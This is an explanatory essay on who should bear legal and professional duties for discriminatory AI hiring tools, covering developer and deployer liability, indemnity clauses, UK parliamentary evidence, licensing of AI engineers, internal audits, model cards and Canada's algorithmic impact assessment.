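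With police facial recognition in Britain, both the developer's and the deployer's care matters. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Great Britain's equality regulator, discussed it with Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the algorithm used with the national police database had a false positive rate of up to 9.9% for Black women. Stephenson attributed this to the data. But she added that London's police had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic-minority populations, which was a policy decision. Fixing either the algorithm's accuracy or the placement of the cameras would leave the other problem in place.

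The same technology shows why leaving testing to deployers can be wasteful. In *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the published record of an earlier Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE said that the 43 territorial police forces could each set their own policies and accuracy standards. They had no central facility for testing on police data and often relied on marketing claims, even though one good test could have served all of them.

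### Why contracts may not correct a badly placed duty

If developers and employers could bargain freely, it might not matter much who had the duty. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the cheapest precautions wherever the law puts the cost. In the example, precautions by the developer would add $1,250 to each customer's bill and prevent $18,000 of harm. Employers that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safer product.

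The market for hiring software is far from meeting those conditions. An employer usually can't tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, so a careful developer may struggle to charge more. Bargaining power is also unequal. A multinational can ask a vendor to rewrite its contract, but a company with 60 employees usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms or go to a competitor whose terms may be similar.

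Indemnity clauses and liability caps can undo what a legislature intended. Suppose rejected applicants win $200,000 from an employer. A vendor that has agreed to indemnify the employer would reimburse the full amount, but if the contract also caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, say $30,000, the employer still loses $170,000. An indemnity clause can also require the employer to pay when applicants sue the vendor. A vendor with that protection has little to lose from selling a discriminatory tool, even where the law makes developers liable.

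Compliance duties are harder to escape because a regulator can pursue a developer that has not run a required test, whatever its contracts say. The developer might still try to make its customers cover the cost, which is one reason a legislature might ban certain indemnity clauses, as Colorado has.

The people most affected by these contracts have no part in negotiating them. Suppose an employer expects applicants to recover only 5% of the harm, because most never find out why they were rejected. Developer care is then worth $900 to that employer, less than the $1,250 it would cost. The employer's own check would cost $5,000 and be worth only $500 to it. Both companies would serve their own interests by doing nothing, and applicants would suffer $12 million of harm, most of which could have been prevented for $2.5 million.

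The safer product would be worth buying only if an employer expected to pay for at least about 7% of the harm, and its own check would be worthwhile only if it expected to pay for at least half. Somewhat stronger liability might therefore create a market for better models while still giving employers too little reason to check their results. This is an argument for a compliance duty on deployers, even if developers can prevent more harm.

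### What is known about the contracts

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final statement on liability for AI harms. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says the statement's central conclusion is that existing English law can generally deal with these harms. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, from the Society for Computers and Law, reports that contracts will remain the main way of allocating AI risks within supply chains, and that for many vendors and customers, commercial negotiations rather than courts will settle the most important questions about liability.

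This is not very reassuring for a rejected applicant. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, draws on the Taskforce's draft to explain that English law generally allows claims for purely economic harm only where one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other, which usually involves a contract. Lost wages are economic harm, and applicants have no contract with the developer. According to *AI liability clarified?*, an article on the final statement, developers of general-purpose models will also not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen. Applicants can still bring discrimination claims against employers under Britain's Equality Act, but these claims are expensive. Stephenson told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition did not recognise him. He could not have afforded his case without her commission's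 support.

Louise Hooper, a barrister who gave evidence alongside Lefley, thought it "utterly inappropriate" that very large companies could make their customers pay for the companies' own mistakes. She also said US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If so, a developer could pass on a risk that its customer can't insure, and taxpayers would bear that risk when the customer is a public body.

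This evidence shows more about what contracts can do than about what they usually do. The Taskforce analysed legal principles, and Hooper gave the committee her professional opinion without figures on how often vendors use such terms. Nissenbaum's 1996 remarks on software licences show that the practice is not new, but it remains unclear how often hiring-software vendors cap their liability or indemnify customers against discrimination claims.

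In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that US Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The draft targets harm by AI agents, which act with some independence, so it may not help people rejected by an ordinary scoring tool.

### The UK committee's developer-first statement

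The clearest official statement of the developer-first view is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee concluded that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. It said deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants responsibility to lie "with those who are best able" to prevent harm.

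The committee's summary of its findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives a further reason. UK laws that might cover AI apply mainly when somebody uses a system, and regulators have no power to test systems before release or to stop the release of dangerous ones. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in evidence that working with developers and engineers at the start was among the most effective things the office did, but that it had no veto over new products.

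The committee's recommendations focus less on developers than its diagnosis does. It proposes that companies at every stage of the supply chain carry out due diligence, with requirements that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, while low-risk uses such as shopping and planning social events would have lighter requirements. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee considers the EU's AI Act a possible starting point for defining these duties.

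This is close to the shared position, which Lefley compared to the law on knives. That law restricts who may make, sell and carry them. Each person has a separate duty, so nobody has to decide in advance who would be to blame for a stabbing. Compliance duties on developers and deployers could work the same way. Courts would still have to divide responsibility after a harm, and one committee member foresaw "very complex causation arguments".

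One of the committee's reasons, its concern about "large and powerful" developers and weaker deployers, also fits hiring software imperfectly. The committee's inquiry covered everything from sexualised deepfakes to facial recognition. In hiring, the deployer is often the larger company, as when Pfizer uses a tool from HireVue. Pfizer doesn't need protection from HireVue's bargaining power, though it may still be unable to retrain HireVue's model. The committee's point about who can identify and prevent harm therefore applies more widely than its point about power.

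The government was due to respond by 14 November but had not done so by 1 December, when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) called for legislation with mandatory duties "across the AI lifecycle". The signatories are campaigning organisations and academics, not neutral observers, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no bill had followed by the time the committee reported. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also listed liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

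### Prices, small developers and open-weight models

Developers would probably pass much of the cost of new duties on to their customers. For the developer with 400 customers, this would mean up to $1,250 each, which is modest compared with the harm prevented. But employers would pay the higher price while applicants received most of the benefit, so employers could reasonably complain that the duty makes them worse off. A legislature would have to answer that employers had been saving money at applicants' expense.

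The objection is more serious for small developers, because testing costs much the same whether a product has ten customers or 4,000. If testing costs $500,000, the smaller company would pay $50,000 per customer to prevent $18,000 of harm, while the larger one would pay $125 per customer. If small developers gave up, more employers would use the same few models, which would make algorithmic monoculture worse.

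A legislature could exempt small developers, but applicants to their customers would lose protection. A threshold based on how many people a tool scores would reflect risk better than one based on the number of customers, since a start-up with two very large employers may score more people than an established vendor with 100 small ones. Reducing the cost of testing would also help. If shared test data or an independent laboratory, as Obermeyer has proposed, cut the cost to $100,000, developer care would pay for itself with six customers instead of 28.

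The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run, often without charge. It has no list of customers, can't make users install a corrected version and may have no revenue to pay for tests. If the law held the developer responsible for every later use, it might stop publishing its models. Small companies that build on them would then depend more on the large vendors.

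A duty limited to the developer's own choices would be less of a deterrent. An integrator that builds a résumé tool on a general-purpose model would be responsible for testing it for hiring. But a company that publishes an open-weight model specifically for scoring résumés knows its purpose and can test it before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggested that policymakers consider how a system is released when they allocate responsibilities. Testing before release is also more valuable because no one can recall a published model. *Guardrails for growth* calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, although it mainly concerns the most capable models, not discrimination.

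### Whether deployers would become careless

If developers must test their products, employers may decide that they no longer need to check anything, as Razis warned. This warning is consistent with a 2010 review, cited in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026), which found that people, including experts, tend to defer to automated outputs and examine them less closely than their own judgments. An official-looking test report might make a recruiter even less likely to question a score. However, the review did not study how employers respond to duties on developers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

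In the example with 400 customers, giving the duty to the developer alone would still be cheaper even if employers became careless. If every employer stopped checking because the developer had tested the tool, the total would be $5.3 million instead of $3.3 million, still well below the $10 million total when only deployers take care. Employers could do worse, for instance by using the tool for jobs it was never meant for. But the harm per customer would have to rise from $12,000 to more than $23,750 before the developer-only arrangement cost more.

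Giving employers their own duty is the better remedy, because liability alone may not persuade them to check. The law can also make clear that a developer's test does not satisfy the employer's duty to monitor.

### Whether those who profit should answer for the decision

The fairness objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the costs. An employer that chooses to use a hiring tool saves recruiters' time and gains any advantage from rejecting people quickly. It seems wrong for that employer to say that another company should have prevented the discrimination because that company could have done so more cheaply. Montgomery argues that software can't bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed the tool, set its thresholds, supplied its data, configured it, bought it and benefited from it.

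Calabresi treated justice as a separate requirement that could rule out an arrangement however much money it saved. Reed and colleagues also consider more than the cost of prevention. They would allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. They argue that putting the whole burden on any one company would make it answer for things it neither knew about nor controlled.

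The developer also profits, however. It earns a fee from every customer, and may make more from a discriminatory tool than any single employer saves by using it. Benefiting from a decision is also a better reason to make a company pay compensation than to make it run a particular test. A law could require the developer to search for less discriminatory models, since only it can build them, and still let rejected applicants sue the employer. That would answer much of the objection about profit without requiring 400 employers to do work they can't do.

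Comparing costs would not settle who should bear every duty. Job applicants apply to the employer, not to a software company they may never have heard of, and they can reasonably expect the employer to explain a rejection and correct a mistake. Those obligations would belong to the employer even if the developer could meet them more cheaply. The employer can also refuse to buy a tool until it has seen test results for the kind of people it expects to apply, and it is fair to ask this of an employer that wants the savings from using the tool.

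## Whether the duties should reach the engineers themselves

A company can carry out a duty only through the people who work for it. If the law requires the developer of the résumé tool to test for disparities, someone at the company has to find the data, run the test and decide what to do if the impact ratio for women is 0.60. The law can let the company choose who does this work, or it can make particular people answerable for it.

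### Company duties, named roles and licences

If the duty falls on the company, a regulator can fine the developer for a missing test but does not deal with its engineers. The company assigns the work and disciplines employees who fail to do it.

The law can also require someone in a particular role to answer for the company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. These officers have authority over the people who prepare the accounts. A similar law could make a developer's head of engineering certify that the company had tested a hiring tool before selling it.

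A professional duty applies to the engineer personally, whoever employs them. A board licenses the engineer to practise and can revoke the licence, as with doctors.

| Proposal | Who answers for a missing bias test | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Company duty | The developer | A fine or a ban on selling the tool |
| Named role | The developer and the officer who certified the test | A penalty for the officer as well |
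| Licence | The engineer responsible for the work | Suspension or loss of the licence |

A legislature could combine all three. A voluntary oath would be much weaker, because an engineer who broke it could keep working. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes one for AI engineers, the "Hinton Oath."

### The case for licensing AI engineers

*Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) notes that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. The American council that writes engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013, but it had attracted only 81 candidates when the council decided to drop it. Most software engineers could work without a licence, so they had little reason to take the exam.

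Chinmayi Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes to make a licence compulsory for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Harmful AI results from engineering decisions, such as using poor data or testing badly.
2. Engineers make these decisions because they do not know better, or because their employers tell them to cut corners.
3. Customers cannot judge the quality of an AI system, regulators lack expertise and speed, and lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed.
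4. Medicine and accounting had similar problems and raised their standards by becoming professions.
5. AI engineering should therefore become a licensed profession too.

Sharma supports the first premise by pointing to the hundreds of AI tools developers produced early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. One review she cites found none of 62 diagnostic and prognostic models fit for clinical use. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost also supports this premise, since its bias came from the choice of label. It fits the second premise less well, because its engineers may have been competent and under no unusual pressure, given that predicting cost was normal in their industry.

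Sharma's plan needs several new institutions. Universities would offer accredited degrees with compulsory courses on safety and ethics. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would grant licences and decide which work requires one. Academic research and volunteer open-source projects could remain exempt. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards for each field. Tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues or the public and could order more training, impose fines or revoke a licence.

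People harmed by an engineer's malpractice could also sue, even if they had no contract with the engineer. This would give rejected applicants a claim against someone on the developer's side. Few applicants would learn enough to bring that claim, so complaints from the engineer's colleagues may matter more, since they could know that nobody had run the test.

### How a licence would let an engineer refuse an order

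Suppose a test of the résumé tool gives women an impact ratio of 0.60, and a manager wants to release it on Monday without looking for a less discriminatory version. An engineer can object, but in most of the United States the company can dismiss an employee for almost any reason and ask someone else to finish the job. With a licence, the dispute could go differently:

1. The profession has a standard that forbids releasing a hiring model with such a disparity before searching for an alternative.
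2. The engineer refuses, because complying would be malpractice and could cost the licence.
3. The manager cannot give the work to an unlicensed person, and a licensed replacement would have to follow the same standard.
4. The company probably pays for its engineers' malpractice insurance, so it has a financial reason to withdraw the order.

Sharma compares this with a hospital, which cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would compromise care. She also thinks engineers should sometimes refuse a project altogether, such as hiring software that supposedly assesses applicants' personalities, which she says has no scientific basis.

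The third step gives the engineer most of the power. It would fail if the company could move the work to an unlicensed team abroad, so the law would have to require a licensed engineer's approval for any tool sold in the country. The standard would also have to be specific, because a manager can more easily argue that releasing the tool is in the public interest than that a missing test took place.

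### Where the comparison with medicine and civil engineering fails

Medical standards were poor before medicine became a modern profession. According to a history that Sharma cites, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and trained surgeons would drop an instrument and keep using it without resterilising it. Doctors then campaigned for licences, and medical schools introduced entrance exams and longer courses. Patient care improved, but medical science was also advancing quickly, so the improvement was not due to licensing alone.

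AI engineering has no agreed standard of care comparable to medicine's. For this reason, the legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma cites, doubts that courts should judge AI engineers as professionals. Sharma replies that licensing would push the field to develop standards, and that no profession has complete ones. She is right about simple rules, since a board could already forbid engineers to release a hiring model that nobody had tested by demographic group. Deciding how much accuracy a developer should give up to reduce a disparity would be much harder. The lending company Upstart and its independent monitor could not agree on that after almost two years. A board could pick a number, but that would be a policy choice that engineering knowledge alone does not settle.

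Malpractice law could even protect common mistakes. Courts usually compare a professional's work with what competent colleagues ordinarily do, which Sharma welcomes because it stops juries from punishing careful engineers for unavoidable errors. But if a patient had sued over the health-care algorithm, its engineers would have had a good defence even though the product was biased, because their industry routinely predicted cost. Sharma expects professional standards to improve what engineers ordinarily do, but the board would have to notice the mistake first.

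An AI engineer also has no single client. A doctor normally acts for the patient, while an engineer at the résumé company has to consider an employer, several hundred customers and many applicants. Other professions do protect outsiders, since accountants can owe duties to investors and structural engineers must protect everyone who uses a building. But a building's owner and visitors all want it to be safe, whereas an employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about whether another bias test is worth the delay.

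Sharma's best example of personal responsibility comes from civil engineering. In 1981 walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He argued afterwards that each engineer was responsible for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the last test.

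That rule depends partly on engineers having established methods. A structural engineer could have calculated from the drawings that the change at the hotel roughly doubled the load on a connection. The résumé tool's engineers have no comparable way to calculate what the impact ratio will be at each employer. The company may also update the model a month after the engineer approves it.

Sharma acknowledges that licensed professions sometimes serve their own interests. Cosmetologists in the United States need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and state medical boards often lack the money and staff to discipline bad doctors. She would put members of the public on the engineers' board, fund it properly and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. But the federal government has retreated from disparate impact,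 so a board appointed in late 2026 would probably not require engineers to test for it.

### What engineers think they are responsible for

With a licence, engineers would take on responsibility for harms that many of them see as somebody else's concern. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and academia. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. Engineers build AI systems from separate modules, and those interviewed tended to see harms outside their own module as a matter for the person before or after them in the supply chain.

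The attitude is understandable and sometimes accurate. An engineer who worked only on the résumé parser in the earlier example could not have found the disparity that the parser and ranker caused together. But if everyone thinks this way, nobody tests the two together. The interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, and 27 people are too few to compare different kinds of company.

In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects, including facial recognition and sign-language translation, at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The researchers found that data scientists and programmers did most of the testing for bias, so the people who built a model were largely checking their own work. The company's software testers, whom the researchers had expected to be in charge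 of this testing, mainly helped to define scenarios.

They mostly improvised their methods. Some relied on accuracy, precision and recall. These general measures of how often a model is right can hide a disparity between groups. One participant said that pressure for quick results had harmed the team's analysis of bias. None of the four projects involved hiring, and one company cannot represent the industry.

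*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Since 2023, many participants have described regular procedures, and some companies have created specialist jobs.

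Engineers often lack the authority and resources for responsible-AI work. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave this work lower priority than other development. Engineers who wanted to spend money on it or delay a launch often met resistance from their leaders. More than 120 studies also found that even the people assigned to the work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. Without that column, a résumé model could still infer sex from a first name or a career break, and the disparity would be harder to measure.

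Research on finance, health care and human resources found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Start-ups found it harder than large companies to support this work. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study whose participants mostly worked in teams of 4 to 12, warns that its results may not apply to large companies with dedicated teams or review boards.

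Most of this evidence is what people told interviewers, and five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft. Still, it supports both parts of Sharma's second premise. It is good evidence that many engineers lack the knowledge to test for discrimination, and fairly good evidence that many who have the knowledge lack the time or authority. Training would help with knowledge, but a licence would help with authority only if engineers could use it in practice to refuse.

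A company duty can give engineers some authority too. Deng and colleagues report that people often won support for this work by telling their leaders about existing or expected regulation. Lenders' staff told Black and colleagues something similar about examinations by regulators. An engineer at the résumé company could refuse to skip a legally required test by saying that the company would be breaking the law. The duty would not protect the engineer's job as well as a licence might, but a legislature could add protection against retaliation without setting up a profession.

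### Letting engineers provide evidence and others judge it

If engineers lack the independence to judge their own models, the company can ask other employees to do it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an internal audit for this purpose, drawing on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. The audit takes place before release, and its five stages would apply to the résumé tool roughly as follows.

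| Stage | What engineers and product staff provide | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product plan and the principles it should follow | Consider which applicants the tool could harm, and how |
| Mapping | Interviews and records of earlier versions | Record who worked on what, and start a list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | A model card and a description of the training data | Check that the documents are complete |
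| Testing | Access to the model | Test for the most serious and likely failures |
| Reflection | A plan for repairs, written with the auditors | Report the results and remaining risks to the company's leaders |

The engineers still have plenty to do, but they no longer decide alone whether their work is good enough. The auditors can also examine the whole product. Raji and colleagues want them to interview staff because decisions that each make sense to one team can together cause a failure. If a company sold the parser and the ranker together, its auditors could test both at several cut-offs, which each team might think is outside its job.

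Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented products. For a photo booth that detects smiles, the audit leads to more varied training data and a few design changes. For a tool that predicts child abuse, the company may have to stop the project. Because both cases are invented, they provide no evidence that the method reduces discrimination.

The main weakness is that the auditors work for the company they audit. They can recommend that it abandon a product, but its leaders decide. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, accept that auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can become a way to protect its reputation. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that internal review boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority.

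A law requiring audits might produce little more than paperwork. Deng and colleagues recall Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Many created personnel procedures that courts accepted as signs of good faith, even where their practices had hardly changed. Developers could use audit reports in the same way.

A law could give the auditors more independence. EU data-protection law already forbids a company to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and requires the officer to report to the highest level of management. A developer's auditors could have the same protection. The law could also require a named executive to read their report and sign the decision to release the product. If the report gave an impact ratio of 0.60, the executive could not later claim that the engineers had concealed it.

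### The moral crumple zone

Making individuals answerable risks blaming the wrong ones. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with a complex automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

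Elish wrote about operators, but engineers can end up in the same position. Suppose the résumé company gives a junior data scientist two days to test the tool and no data on applicants' sex. The data scientist signs the form, and the tool turns out to reject far too many women. The company can say it relied on a qualified professional, dismiss the data scientist and keep the same deadlines. A licence might make this defence more convincing.

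Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that the alternative may be no responsibility at all. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility can be spread so thinly across roles, teams and levels of management that nobody is answerable for a harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. These are versions of the problem of many hands, and naming a responsible person solves part of the problem because a regulator then knows whom to question.

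This reply is persuasive if the person has real authority. The engineer whose seal was on the Hyatt design could have refused to approve it. A head of engineering can usually delay a release and ask for more staff, whereas the junior data scientist can do neither. The law should therefore hold people personally responsible if they have the power to stop a release, and keep the company liable as well so that it gains nothing by blaming an employee. The law could also let engineers record their objections, which would help a regulator see who overruled them.

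To prevent discrimination, holding a named executive responsible is currently a better choice than licensing every engineer. The executive controls the budget and the schedule, and a legislature could create the role without waiting for engineers to agree on professional standards. Licensing would become more attractive if engineers developed standards precise enough to justify a refusal.

### When AI agents write the code

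Many engineers now instruct AI agents, which write and test much of the code. An agent cannot lose a licence or pay a fine, so responsibility has to stay with people or companies. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, does not allow AI agents to sign off contributions. Its guidance on AI coding assistants requires a person to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

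Sharma's comparison with the engineer's seal fits this arrangement quite well. A structural engineer who seals a design has rarely drawn every part of it, and doctors and lawyers already supervise people without licences. The difficulty is the amount of work to check. If agents propose 100 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the engineer needs almost 17 hours to review them all. An engineer who approves them all anyway is close to becoming a moral crumple zone, with formal control over the code but little knowledge of it.

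Reading the code might not reveal discrimination. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to make the résumé tool more accurate, and the agent adds the length of each employment gap as a feature. The code may contain no errors, and nobody has decided to lower women's scores. Comparing men's and women's selection rates could still expose the problem, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Personal responsibility therefore makes more sense for a few decisions than for every line of code. A named person can choose the outcome the model predicts, approve the test data, and decide whether to release the tool after seeing the results. The developer can also require agents to log their changes, so an auditor who finds a disparity can trace it to a feature and the instruction that led to that feature.

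## Who writes model cards and who writes impact assessments

An auditor can trace a disparity to its source only if the developer and the deployer both recorded what they did. The developer usually does this in a model card, which describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. The deployer does it in an impact assessment, which sets out whom its use of the model may harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it. Legislatures have begun to require such documents. The EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, and Colorado's law lists the documentation developers must give their customers.

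### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model they release. The main idea was to report results separately for each group, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. The paper drew a comparison with car safety, where testers added crash dummies with typically female proportions only after research showed that women suffered serious head injuries in side impacts more often than men.

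The proposed card has nine sections. The last column of this table shows how the developer of the résumé tool might fill them in.

| Section | What the developer records | Invented entry for the résumé tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, its version, date and type, and whom to contact | Version 3.2, March 2026. Scores résumés from 0 to 100. |
| Intended use | The main purpose and users, and uses to avoid | Helps recruiters rank applicants for office jobs in the United States. Not for rejecting anyone automatically. |
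| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Sex, race, age, disability and career breaks may matter. Tests covered sex and race only. |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and any cut-offs | Selection rates and impact ratios at cut-offs of 60, 75 and 85. |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing, and why the developer chose it | 20,000 résumés from 12 customers, half from men and half from women. Excludes applicants who did not state their sex. |
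| Training data | The same details, as far as the developer can give them | 400,000 résumés from 2018 to 2024, 38% of them from women. Employers' names are confidential. |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Women's impact ratio is 0.84, 0.73 and 0.65 at the three cut-offs. Results by race are in an appendix. |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and attempts to reduce them | Career breaks could lower women's scores, so the model ignores their length. |
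| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice to users | No tests yet for age or disability. Check selection rates among your own applicants. |

The impact ratios are based on the assumption that men's scores average 60 and women's 57, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. An employer that interviews everybody above 60 would select 50% of men and 42% of women. One that interviews only those above 85 would select 4.8% of men and 3.1% of women. If the card gave only the ratio for a cut-off of 60, it would badly mislead the second employer.

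Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an online card have a slider for viewing results at any cut-off. For models that produce scores, they also suggest reporting each group's average and spread. An employer could use those figures to calculate that a cut-off of 80 would select about 9.1% of men and 6.3% of women, a ratio of 0.69, even though the developer never tested that cut-off.

They also want results for combinations of groups. Their example is a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976, in which the judges reasoned that a company that employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. A model card that reports results by sex and by race only separately could hide the same kind of discrimination.

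A card also becomes out of date when the model changes. One of the paper's two sample cards covers the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 treated different groups' terms much more evenly. A customer with the card for the wrong version would have misjudged the product.

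None of the format's suggested prompts covers which outcome the model learned to predict, or why the developer chose it. This is a serious gap for detecting discrimination. That choice caused the disparity in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, and its manufacturer could have filled in all nine sections without revealing the problem. Mitchell and colleagues allow developers to add to the sections, and for hiring software the most useful addition is the predicted outcome and the reason for choosing it. The résumé tool's card would then disclose that the model predicts whether past recruiters invited an applicant to an interview.

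### How a datasheet differs

A datasheet describes a dataset, not a model. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply sheets on how their components perform under different conditions. A datasheet for the résumé tool's training data would explain whose résumés they were, who labelled them, what instructions and pay the labellers received, and how often they agreed. Mitchell and colleagues leave such details to the datasheet so that the model card can stay short.

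The two documents may need different authors. If the developer bought its résumés from a job board, the job board knows most about them. If the developer trains a separate model on each employer's past hires, the employer has to contribute to the datasheet, because it may be the only one who knows, for example, that it stopped recruiting at a women's college in 2021. Developers can also train many models on the same dataset, so several developers can learn of a problem that one company records in a datasheet.

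### Canada's impact assessment

In Canada's federal government, the deployer of an automated system is responsible for its impact assessment, even when an outside company built the system. Since April 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal institutions to assess automated systems that they use to make administrative decisions about people, or to help make them. The duty normally falls on the senior official in charge of the programme that uses the system, who must complete the assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use.

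The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk questions cover six areas. The last column gives a rough idea of who would know the answers if an employer used the same questions for the résumé tool.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation and the groups it serves | 10 | 22 | Deployer |
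| System, including its capabilities and who developed and configured it | 9 | 17 | Both |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning and how it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | Mostly the developer |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Deployer |
| Impact, including effects on rights, health and income, and how easily somebody can reverse them | 20 | 52 | Mostly the deployer |
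| Data, including its type and source and any measures to reduce bias | 16 | 55 | Both |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The scoring works as follows:

1. The department adds up its points for risk, out of 169.
2. It adds up its points for precautions, out of 77. These include consulting the people affected, checking that data is representative, keeping an audit trail and letting people challenge decisions.
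3. If it has at least 80% of the points for precautions, it subtracts 15% from the risk score.
4. It converts the result to a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV (very high impact).

A system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, belongs in Level III. If the department has 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II, but with 61 points it stays in Level III.

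The level determines which safeguards the directive requires, such as the type of peer review and how much people must be involved in decisions. At every level, departments must test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. They complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The level mainly reflects how much harm a system could do, so a biased model and a fair one could receive similar scores if they make the same kind of decision.

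When a supplier doesn't provide the information needed to answer a question, the department is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably cautious for questions about precautions, because the department gets no credit for a precaution it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, it makes the system look safer. If the true score is 90 and the developer withholds answers worth 10 points, the department records 80 points, or 47%, and the system drops from Level III to Level II, which requires fewer safeguards. It would be better to give unknown answers to risk questions the highest score, since departments would then have a reason to press their suppliers for information.

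The guidance advises departments to ask their lawyers early whether trade secrets will limit their ability to inspect and test a system. A department that asks before signing a contract can make access a condition of the purchase.

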